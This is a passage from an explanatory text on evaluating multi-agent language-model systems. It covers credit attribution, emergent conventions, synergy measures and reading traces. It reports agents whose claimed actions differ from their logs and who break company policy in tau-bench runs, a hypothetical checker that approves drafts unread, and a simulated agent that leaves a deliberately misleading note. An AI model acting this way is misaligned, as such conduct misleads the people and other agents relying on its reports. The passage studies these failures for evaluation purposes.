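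The 45% threshold is a rough guide. It predicted the direction of the result in 15 of 16 cases on the last two benchmarks. But decentralised teams did 5.6% better on office work even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams did 19.2% worse on command-line tasks even though single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakened when the researchers accounted for the dependence between results from the same benchmark.

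Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to predict how well a system would do. It picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and success on a new benchmark was hard to predict. The formula explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula that used only the model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents explained about 36% (R² = 0.360), so measuring coordination in detail improved the predictions very little.

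For a task without a benchmark, the method is more useful than the numbers. The council can't apply the 45% threshold without knowing how often a single agent's reports are sound, and finding out would require specialists to grade a sample. But it can use the same prompts and tools for several arrangements and have readers compare the reports.

An evaluator can also look at whether the work can be divided among agents. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation while another read company filings. In Minecraft, crafting a wall took a single agent three steps, while a team wasted effort by sending one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The bypass report includes both work that can be divided and work that can't. Agents can collect traffic counts from different towns in parallel, but they need those counts before they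 can estimate the effect of the bypass.

### Organisation or extra tokens?

The mathematics experiment by Lattimer and colleagues suggests that organisation can matter a great deal. Three systems, all using GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted 23 problems. The independent agents solved 35%, an ordinary team of four solved 57%, and the system that explored alternatives solved 78%. The team of four and the best system differ by about five problems.

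These percentages measure the value of organisation only if the three systems had similar budgets. Exploring alternatives and having a team check each promising answer can take many more model calls than solving a problem once. The number of agents doesn't measure the budget, since four agents may work for an hour or a day. Crediting the management method requires each system's token count, including failed attempts, and ideally a result for independent agents given as many tokens as the best system used. The same researchers also ran ten agents on another test, ProgramLab, either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, and which one was better depended on the task. This is more direct evidence that organisation matters, because the number of agents stayed the same.

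Anthropic's research system is a clearer case of extra computation. A lead agent plans a search and sends several subagents to look for information in parallel. Anthropic's post *How we built our multi agent research system* reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. For example, the group found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. According to the post's figures, quoted in Willison's blog note *Anthropic* (2025), single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A group therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

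Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain came from a different test, so this doesn't show that tokens produced 80% of that gain. It also doesn't show that one agent with four times the tokens would have done as well. A single agent can hold only so much text in its context, and dividing a search among subagents lets the system use more tokens productively. Independent searchers with a final call to merge their findings would have been a better baseline than a single agent, because they too would have had separate contexts.

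Anthropic's later study, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), compared coordinated and independent agents searching for security flaws in software. According to Park and colleagues, it reports that the coordinated agents found more flaws but used more tokens and searched more widely. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible might still choose the coordinated group for its wider search, but someone with a fixed budget has less reason to do so.

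### Which agent deserves the credit?

If the report team does better than its baselines, the council may want to know which agents to keep or improve. Suppose specialists mark the reports out of 100. The researcher alone scores 40, the researcher with the planner 50, the researcher with the checker 60, and all three 80. Any group without the researcher produces no report and scores 0.

The simplest measure, leave-one-out, credits each agent with the drop in score when it alone is missing. The planner gets 80 − 60 = 20, the researcher 80 − 0 = 80 and the checker 80 − 50 = 30. These add up to 130, more than the team's score of 80, because points that depend on several agents are counted once for each of them. Without the researcher there is nothing to plan or check, so the researcher's 80 includes everything the other two contribute.

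The Shapley value, from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games, divides the score among the agents so that the shares add up to the total. Each agent's share is what it adds to the score when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes this method for sharing rewards among language-model agents.

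| Order of joining | Planner adds | Researcher adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, researcher, checker | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Planner, checker, researcher | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Researcher, planner, checker | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Researcher, checker, planner | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Checker, planner, researcher | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Checker, researcher, planner | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 8.3 | 58.3 | 13.3 |

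Before rounding, the averages add up to 80. In general, if v(S) is the score of a group S and n is the number of agents, agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of agents in it.

The better measure depends on the decision. If the council is considering switching off the checker, leave-one-out is the better measure, because the reports would lose 30 points, not 13.3. Shapley values make more sense for dividing a fixed total, such as a payment among companies that each supplied an agent.

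Leave-one-out fails when two agents can do the same job. If the council adds an identical second checker, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit, though removing both would lower the score by 30 points. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure when every role has a clone. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that Shapley values divide credit equally among duplicated reasoning attempts, whereas leave-one-out can underestimate it. In the report team, each checker would get a Shapley value of about 4.2. The second checker therefore gets as much credit as the first while adding nothing to the finished report, although *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues that an agent gains almost no credit by duplicating another's work.

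### The difficulty of removing an agent

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every possible group of agents. Three agents form seven groups, ten form 1,023 and 20 form more than a million. With ten agents, five reports from each group and two days of a specialist's time per report, the marking would take more than 10,000 days. An evaluator can estimate the values from fewer groups by drawing some joining orders at random and averaging the results. Treating agents with the same role as one unit also reduces the work, and it suits the council, which probably cares more about whether checking is useful than about which of six checkers did it.

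The calculation is even harder if readers can only compare reports in pairs. Their choices can produce ratings like those in chess, but a group that delivers no report would lose every comparison and have no finite rating. One solution is to keep the researcher in every version and measure only what the planner and checker add. All four remaining versions produce reports. With the marks above, the planner adds 10 points if it joins before the checker and 20 if it joins after, an average of 15. The checker adds 20 if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, an average of 25. These averages add up to the 40 points by which the full team beats the researcher alone. The same calculation with ratings would split the full team's rating lead over the researcher between the planner and the checker.

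Removing an agent may also change how the others behave. A researcher told that it has no checker may verify its own claims more carefully, so the drop in score would understate the checker's usual contribution. If the researcher isn't told, it may wait for comments that never arrive, which would make the checker seem more valuable than it is. The scores of 0 for groups without a researcher have the same weakness, because a planner built on a capable model could probably write a report if asked.

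The evaluator therefore has to decide what removal means before running the test. Removing a checker without warning the other agents tests how well the team would cope if the checker crashed. Deciding whether to include a checker at all requires a different test, in which the evaluator also rewrites the other agents' instructions and lets them use the checker's budget. Credit from either test is an average over many reports, so it can't show which agent caused the mistake in a particular report. That requires the trace of the run.

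## Can emergent behaviour be measured?

Removing one agent at a time shows what each contributes to a score. But groups can develop habits that don't affect any score, and tests of single agents can miss them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, watched such a habit form in a simple game. Whole populations of agents came to use the same name, although each agent was only trying to match its current partner.

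### A convention that no agent set out to create

The researchers repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games, but the researchers did not tell it in the prompt that it belonged to a population or that its partners changed. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama.

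Matches were rare at first, but with every model the population settled on one letter, and with all except the oldest Llama it did so by round 15. Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, which may be because agents sometimes favoured those letters from the start. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most began with "A", and the population always settled on it.

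A game with only the letters Q and M ruled out individual preference as the reason a population settled on one letter. In thousands of trials where agents saw no history, none of the four models significantly preferred either letter. Yet populations of Llama 3 agents settled on M in all 40 runs, according to the study's preprint, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024).

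The bias came from the way agents responded to mixed histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped, so that it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two percentages would have been the same for an agent indifferent to the letters. By their third game, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, which made matches on M more likely and so reinforced the choice of M.

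Repeated runs help separate a bias like this from luck. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) notes that agreement among models might reflect reasoning, systematic bias or random sampling. Luck can't plausibly explain 40 wins out of 40. With the letters F and J, however, F won only 24 of 40 runs. The preprint counts this as a collective bias too, but a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided about 27% of the time.

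Ashery and colleagues also measured how many agents had to keep playing the other letter to overturn the established one. In one population of 48 Llama 3 agents, a single agent was enough. With Llama 2, it took 67% of the population. This threshold is a property of the group, and anyone worried about sabotage would want to know it.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and acted out its known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that every model asked about the game described it as having only two players. Models also described repeating the first successful letter as the best strategy, but if all the agents had done that, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the population would never have agreed. The agents are therefore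 unlikely to have simply recited a known result. Training data may still have shaped how they responded to each history, but an evaluator needs to know about the group's habit wherever it comes from.

### How much a thorough test of one agent can predict

Whether the bias towards M counts as emergent depends on how thoroughly someone studies the individual agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded a model's choice probabilities for each of the 1,365 histories an agent could have with two words and a memory of five games. They then simulated populations by drawing choices from these probabilities, without running the model again, and the results closely matched those of real model populations. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) used the same method for agents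 connected in networks.

So a complete description of one agent, together with the rule for pairing agents, was enough to predict the collective bias, but testing agents without any history was not. For the report team, such a description would need an entry for every draft and message an agent might receive. That is impossible, so the evaluator has to run the whole team.

Group size also affects the outcome. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more favoured the other. GPT-4o groups choosing between another pair settled on the favoured word in 62.6% of runs at the smallest size shown and in effectively all runs at the largest. A test with 24 agents may therefore be a poor guide to how 1,000 would behave.

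### Information that agents carry jointly

In the naming game, the researchers could simply count letters. A more general approach uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing, X, reduces uncertainty about another, Y. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Suppose half of the report team's drafts are sound, and the checker passes half of them and is right 90% of the time, whether a draft is sound or not. The probability that a draft is sound and passes is 0.45, as is the probability that it is unsound and rejected. Each kind of mistake has a probability of 0.05. The mutual information is therefore 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits. A checker that was wrong 90% of the time would also score 0.53 bits, because anyone could predict the truth by reversing its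 verdicts, so mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another but not whether an agent does its job.

With two agents, the information can overlap or exist only in combination. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use a method from 2010 that divides what two agents' behaviour, X₁ and X₂, reveals about an outcome Y into four parts:

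I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either agent, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Taken alone, X₁ and X₂ each provide the redundant information plus their own unique information.

A mix-up like the one in the maze experiment shows pure synergy. Suppose agents A and B each write positions as either (row, column) or (column, row), choosing independently at random. A mix-up occurs whenever their choices differ. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or" (XOR).

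| A's choice | B's choice | Mix-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A's choice alone gives 0 bits of information about the outcome, because the chance of a mix-up is 50% whatever A chooses. The same is true of B's choice. Together, the two choices determine the outcome and give 1 bit. The redundant and unique parts must all be 0, so the whole bit is synergy, and here it is information about a failure.

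### An experiment in guessing numbers

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a game that requires agents to behave differently from one another. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers have to add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

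If the target is 254 and all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all move to 26, it is 260, which is too high. Agents that reason identically can alternate between these totals indefinitely. They would succeed if six guessed 25 and four guessed 26, but they have no way to agree on who guesses which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the *plain* condition, agents received the rules of the game and a recommendation to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the *persona* condition, each agent also had an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the *theory-of-mind* condition, agents had personas and were told to consider what the others might guess and adapt to it.

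For each round t, Riedl recorded how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the target (25.4 in the example). These deviations are the individual states X₁ to X₁₀, and the total error is the group state V. He classified each state as high or low, then applied three tests.

*Emergence capacity* measures synergy in each of the 45 pairs of agents. A pair's score is the synergistic part of the information that the two agents' current guesses provide about both agents' next guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs.

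The *practical criterion* compares the group with its members:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

Suppose the group's current error gives 0.6 bits of information about its next error, and each of the ten agents gives 0.02. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which suggests synergy. If all ten agents instead give the same 0.1 bits of information, the score is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, because the formula subtracts the shared information ten times. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative score as inconclusive. They also warn that if the individual terms are close to zero, a positive score may only mean that the group's error is easy to predict from its own past.

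The *triplet test* compares how much three agents' current guesses reveal about the group's next error with how much the best pair among them reveals. If the third agent adds no information, the coordination doesn't depend on more than two agents at a time.

### Telling synergy from noise

Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high in short games. Suppose two agents guess high or low by tossing coins. Their current guesses carry no information about the next ones, but a direct estimate from ten pairs of consecutive rounds would average about 0.7 bits. The practical criterion tends to be too low because it subtracts ten such estimates from a single one. Riedl used estimators that reduce this error and compared each score with scores from shuffled data.

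The shuffles can be pictured on a table of guesses with a row for each round and a column for each agent. A row shuffle swaps the guesses within a round. The group's total stays the same, but an agent that consistently guessed high loses that role, so if the score falls, it must have depended on stable roles. A column shuffle moves guesses to different rounds. In Riedl's main description, it preserves each agent's own pattern over time but breaks its alignment with the other agents.

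The appendix describes the column shuffle differently. There, Riedl cut the table into two-round blocks and reordered them for all agents together. This keeps the agents aligned within each round but breaks up most of the sequence, including the way each agent's guesses depend on its own earlier ones. A group could then score higher than its shuffled data because of that dependence alone. To address this, Riedl also removed steady trends from the data and, in another check, subtracted what a mechanical agent that always picks the midpoint would have guessed.

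### Different coordination, similar success

The groups' coordination differed significantly between the conditions, but their success rates did not. In the table, a low p-value is strong evidence that scores were higher than those from shuffled data.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion, all groups in the condition | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
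| Triplets' information about the next error | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only under the theory-of-mind prompt. A third agent added almost no information to the best pair, so most of this information was redundant. Groups given this prompt were also the most likely to contain agents with stable individual tendencies. Riedl concludes that the prompt turned loose collections of agents into coordinated groups. If so, the best-coordinated groups had the weakest evidence of synergy on the other two measures, and they didn't win significantly more often.

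Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted success. Unsuccessful groups play longer, which gives them more time to develop synergy, so he measured both over only the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups had finished by then, and he reweighted the others to compensate. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplied the effect of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27 (e^0.24).

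Riedl's explanation is that a group needs agents that pursue the same goal and complement one another. This is plausible and consistent with research on human teams. But he randomised the prompts, not the amount of synergy, so something else about the groups could have produced the pattern. He therefore also estimated how much the theory-of-mind prompt raised success through synergy. The estimate was 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.07 (p = 0.053). He calls this marginal in the main text and significant in the appendix, but it isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

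### What the pooled tests add

Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the practical criterion. Chance would produce about 5%, so this test gives no good reason to call any particular group emergent. But when Riedl pooled all the groups with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both results can be true. If each of 600 groups had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant alone, but their pooled p-value would also be below 10⁻¹⁶ because so many groups would deviate in the same direction. The pooled test therefore supports a small tendency across the whole collection. After Riedl removed time trends, the median score was only 0.073 bits above that of the shuffled data, and more than a quarter of groups scored below it. Pooling also magnifies any flaw in the comparison. If shuffling removes an ordinary habit of individual agents,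 that habit will push every group's score slightly above the shuffled scores, and pooling 600 groups will turn this slight difference into a very small p-value.

The evidence from emergence capacity looks stronger, since about 32% of all groups were individually significant, but the results changed with the method. With guesses sorted into three levels instead of two, the plain and persona groups passed after Riedl removed time trends, and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead used the mechanical agent as the baseline, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second comparison stricter and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' failure in the first to sparse data. Still, either analysis run alone would have led to the opposite conclusion from the other about which prompt produces synergy.

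Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups in each condition. Three of the models also showed signs of emergence on most tests, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed at the game. These results make it less likely that the findings are specific to GPT-4.1. But all the experiments used one game, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour, and Riedl acknowledges that other tasks are needed.

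### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This standard is stricter than the common claim that a team of agents is "more than the sum of its parts", which people often make without saying what would prove them wrong. Anyone who claims emergence would have to name the parts, the outcome and the period over which the parts predict the outcome, so someone else could test the claim.

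This would improve on most claims of emergence, but the amount of synergy depends on a choice that the data can't settle. An evaluator can measure what each agent reveals alone and what both reveal together. That gives three numbers for four unknown parts, so the evaluator has to adopt a rule for redundancy. Rearranging the equations gives

synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundancy.

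Suppose two researchers each look up a separate yes-or-no fact, and the report lists both. If the answers are independent, and yes and no are equally likely for each, each researcher supplies 1 bit and together they supply 2. Both bits seem to be unique information, since the researchers simply divided the work. But one common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, here 1 bit. Synergy is then 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit, even though the researchers' work was unrelated.

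The example applies to emergence capacity, which measures how much two agents' guesses help predict both agents' next guesses. Under the smaller-amount rule, two agents that ignored each other and kept repeating themselves would also get 1 bit of synergy. Riedl's main results use a different rule with the same flaw. He used the smaller-amount rule as a check and called it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but in the equation for two agents, more redundancy means more synergy. The score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that preserves each agent's own habits.

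Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the smaller-amount rule can find redundancy between unrelated sources, and that no rule is best for every purpose because some properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible. For an outcome that occurs only if two random bits are both 1, their appendix calculates 0.311 bits of synergy by one method, whereas the smaller-amount rule would give 0.5. They recommend first testing the software on cases with known answers, such as XOR, and reporting results under a second rule. An evaluator should do both and distrust a finding that appears under only one rule.

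Decomposing information also becomes harder as groups grow. The information from two agents has four parts, but this rises to 18 for three agents, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas regard the full decomposition as intractable for six or more variables. Their alternatives include combining the results for pairs or triplets, as Riedl did, but this can miss synergy among larger sets of agents. For example, if three agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and the outcome is whether the total is odd, all three choices together determine the outcome, but any two reveal nothing about it. A test of pairs would therefore find no synergy, even though the outcome depends entirely on it.

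Requiring synergy would also exclude some behaviour that evaluators need to know about. Once a population in the naming game has settled on M, every agent plays M in every round, so the agents' choices carry no information about what happens next, synergistic or otherwise. Across many runs, any one agent's letter reveals the whole population's, which makes the information redundant. Yet Ashery and colleagues call the convention emergent because it arose from local interactions without central direction, and tests of agents without a history would not have predicted it. Synergy is a reasonable requirement for someone who claims that a team is more than the sum of its parts, but its absence does not show that testing the agents separately is enough.

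### Emergence and success

A group can have plenty of synergy and still be a bad way to do the job. In the guessing game, a single agent guessing the total alone could find any whole number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. The agents needed to complement one another only because the game split the number among ten players who couldn't talk. Riedl states explicitly that he was not trying to show that groups beat single agents.

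Better coordination also doesn't guarantee better results. Gemini 2.0 Flash groups succeeded 75% of the time with personas alone and 71% with the theory-of-mind prompt. For Qwen3, the rates were 71% and 58%. Sellers that jointly keep prices high may also be well coordinated, but at their customers' expense. By contrast, the two researchers who look up separate facts are useful to the council even if they show no synergy under a sensible definition.

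Measuring synergy is more useful for finding out why a team fails. The council could record which units the researcher and the checker use in each report, then have specialists judge whether the figures are right. If neither agent's choice predicts errors but the combination does, correcting the mismatch will help more than replacing either agent. This requires enough graded reports. With 20 reports, two yes-or-no records unrelated to the specialists' verdict would together appear to give about 0.11 bits of information about it, and with 200 about 0.01. The council would also have to suspect that units were a problem before recording them, since the calculation can't uncover behaviour that nobody measured.

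## What do the records of a run show that the final result hides?

Reading the trace of a run can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure and that often don't show in the final result. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a suite of tools for testing multi-agent systems, reports that failed runs often finish without any error message. A good result can hide problems too. Suppose the report team delivers a sound report on the bypass. The trace might show that the checker approved the draft without opening a single source. In that case, the report was sound only because the researcher happened to make no mistakes, and the checker may miss errors in the next one.

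### From a trace to a set of labels

A useful trace lists events in order: the instructions each agent received, its messages, the exact input to each tool, what the tool returned, and every change to a shared file. It may also include the agents' written reasoning or notes to themselves. These can reveal a motive, but the reasons a model gives may not match what determined its behaviour.

Reviewers begin by dividing the trace into units, such as single messages or longer episodes. They describe each problem briefly in their own words, for example "checker approves a traffic count without opening the source". After a few dozen traces, the same descriptions recur, and the reviewers group similar ones into categories. Each category needs a written definition, an example, and ideally a near miss that doesn't count. The reviewers then label new traces separately, compare their labels, and rewrite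 any definition they interpreted differently. Social scientists call the finished set of definitions a codebook.

Counts depend on what a reviewer treats as one event. If one reviewer counts ten careless approvals as one episode and another counts them as ten events, their totals will differ even though they noticed the same thing. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three AI models separately labeled ten traces using the same codebook. All three gave the same detailed label to 330 of 523 passages, or 63%, and they agreed less as the categories became finer. The 523 passages were only those the researchers could match across all three models, so the 63% leaves out disagreements about where a passage begins and ends.

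### Agreement beyond chance

A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is, because two reviewers who rarely find a fault will agree on most items anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

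Suppose two reviewers judge 100 of the checker's approvals.

| | Second reviewer: careless | Second reviewer: careful |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: careless | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer: careful | 5 | 85 |

The two reviewers agreed on 90 of the 100 approvals. But each called 10% of the approvals careless, so they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance alone. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. This fits the table better than 90% does, since the reviewers agreed on only 5 of the 15 approvals that at least one of them called careless. If each had called half of the approvals careless and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.8.

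A high kappa shows that reviewers apply the definitions in the same way, but like agents that agree, they can share a mistake.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

The best-known codebook for groups of agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents.

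| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Agents repeat finished steps or lose the history of their conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent restarts the conversation or ignores what another agent told it |
| Task verification | Agents stop too early or check the result incompletely |

Researchers built the categories by reading 150 traces. To test the definitions, three annotators labelled 15 traces over three rounds, reaching a kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds. An AI model then labelled all 1,642 traces, with a kappa of 0.77 against the experts. The 0.88 therefore measures how well three people agreed on a few traces after practising together, not the quality of the labels on the full collection.

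As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes clear, any claim about how common each failure is across the 1,642 traces depends on the AI labeller. This matters most for rare failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces contain a failure, and a labeller finds 40 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or about 48. It would report 88 cases, more than half of them false. The project's page, *MAST* (2025), provides the human and AI labels as separate files, so readers can check the human labels before relying on a category.

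Most of the systems date from the GPT-4o era, so the frequencies are probably a poor guide to current teams. The categories should stay useful longer, though some depend on how a team is built. Shekkizhar and colleagues, whose A²-Failures list covers agents with different principals, note that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations do not arise in MAST's sense when each agent holds its own context.

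The three groups also suggest where to make changes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches them to the task and role descriptions that agents receive, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for deciding that the work is finished. Before changing any of these, the council should check whether the failure also occurs in good runs. If the checker skips sources in 40% of the runs that produce poor reports and in 38% of those that produce sound ones, skipped sources probably don't explain most of the poor reports.

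### The right result by the wrong means

An agent can also reach the result its principal wanted by breaking the principal's rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. Its success score depends largely on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. The researchers tested three models, each working as a single agent, and compared four pairs of records:

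- what the tools returned, and what the agent told the customer
- the company's policy, and what the agent said about it
- the company's policy, and what the agent did
- what the agent said it had done, and the actions in the log

GPT-5, acting as judge, made these comparisons. It also assessed whether the agent had respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. The researchers called a successful run a "corrupt success" if it failed on any of the six points.

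| Model | Shop: all successes | Shop: without violations | Airline: all successes | Airline: without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. In the shop, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the ordinary measure but lower once violations were counted. Counting violations reduced reliability even more. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the shop tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

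GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models being evaluated, so the hand checks are important. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Few of the judge's flags were therefore wrong, at least in the airline tasks. The check covered only flagged runs, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed.

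"Corrupt" is also a strong word for some of these runs. Actions that broke the airline's policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations there. The rest included misstated rules, wrong refund calculations, and promises the agent didn't keep. The researchers disqualify a run for one unanswered question just as they would for an unauthorised refund, and they suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Until then, a company choosing between these models would learn more from the counts for each kind of violation than from the total.

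The same comparisons would work for the report team. An evaluator can compare the text with its sources, the agents' actions with the council's rules, and the sources the checker says it read with the log of pages it opened. For a team, the evaluator also needs to compare what each agent found with what it told its colleagues. The rates in the table are for single agents, so they don't predict what a team would do.

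### Many routes to a good report

An evaluator who judges the process can penalise good work. Suppose the evaluator decides that the report team should plan, search, draft and check, in that order. A team that writes a rough draft first, to find out what it doesn't know, would lose points even if its report were excellent. The same problem arises when judging skilled people, because experts often skip steps that beginners need.

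Cao and colleagues found this fault in τ-bench itself. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways of helping the customer, and in those cases the database comparison penalised an alternative that a plain-language check accepted. The researchers' own validation has a similar weakness. To confirm the judge's 171 findings of harmful or disallowed actions, they looked for actions outside the task's expected list, and this confirmed 155 of them. But an unlisted action might be harmless or part of another good solution, so the test is stronger evidence that an agent left the expected route than that it broke a rule.

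An evaluator can check rules of conduct without prescribing a particular sequence of steps. The rule "Cite no source that nobody has opened" applies equally to a team that reads before drafting and to one that reads afterwards. Cao and colleagues define a run as compliant if every action in it satisfies the policy, whatever the order or number of actions. Software can check some of these rules directly from the log.

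This answers the objection only where good rules exist. Much professional conduct depends on unwritten norms, and the researchers concede that their method can't detect violations of those. Some rules, such as "the checker must approve each paragraph before the researcher starts the next", also just prescribe one way of doing the work. One way to identify such a rule is to ask whether a conscientious expert would ever have a good reason to break it. If so, a violation is a reason to read the trace, but it shouldn't fail the run automatically.

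### Finding behaviour that nobody expected

Rules and codebooks cover only behaviour that somebody anticipated. Finding other behaviour requires reading traces without predefined categories, which people can't do for thousands of runs. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated society in which an AI model does this reading.

Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. They need food to survive, live for at most 100 time steps, and can reproduce, send messages, and leave written notes. In the main condition they have no set goal. A run can last 3,000 steps, so the society may last for many agent lifetimes. Afterwards a separate model, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the logs. The agents never see its assessments, so they can't change their behaviour to suit it.

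The researchers wrote the observer's codebook after exploring early runs, then kept it fixed so that they could compare conditions. For each event or longer-lasting behaviour, the observer must give the time and an exact quotation from the log. If a behaviour fits no other tag, the observer tags it "Unexpected" and describes it in its own words.

One agent left a note warning that food was sparse in the south. In its recorded reasoning, the agent wrote that it wanted to mislead the others and have a clear path to the food. The note alone looks helpful, so counting the notes, or even reading them, would not have revealed this intent.

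The researchers checked the tags with a second AI pass, which compares each one with the log and accepts, corrects or rejects it. This should remove many unsupported tags, but it can't find behaviour that the first pass missed. It also covers only events and behaviours, not the separate list of emergent patterns that "unexpected" belongs to. The observer doesn't need to support those patterns with a quotation either, so the most surprising findings receive the weakest check. The paper mentions comparing the observer's analyses with human assessments, but its results section gives no figures for this comparison.

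One condition of the experiment offers another kind of check, because agents in it could write notes that nobody could read afterwards. If shared notes support collective memory and the division of labour, the observer should find less of both in this condition, and it found the lowest levels of each there. The observer also traced which notes built on earlier ones. The longest chain averaged 175 links in the main condition and 51 where the notes were unreadable, although the societies with unreadable notes lasted longer on average.

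The method produced a chain of 51 links even among notes that nobody could read, so a long chain doesn't prove that agents read one another's notes. The links may not all be mistakes, since agents could remember what they had written or pass ideas on in messages. The gap between the two conditions is better evidence, though each condition had only five runs.

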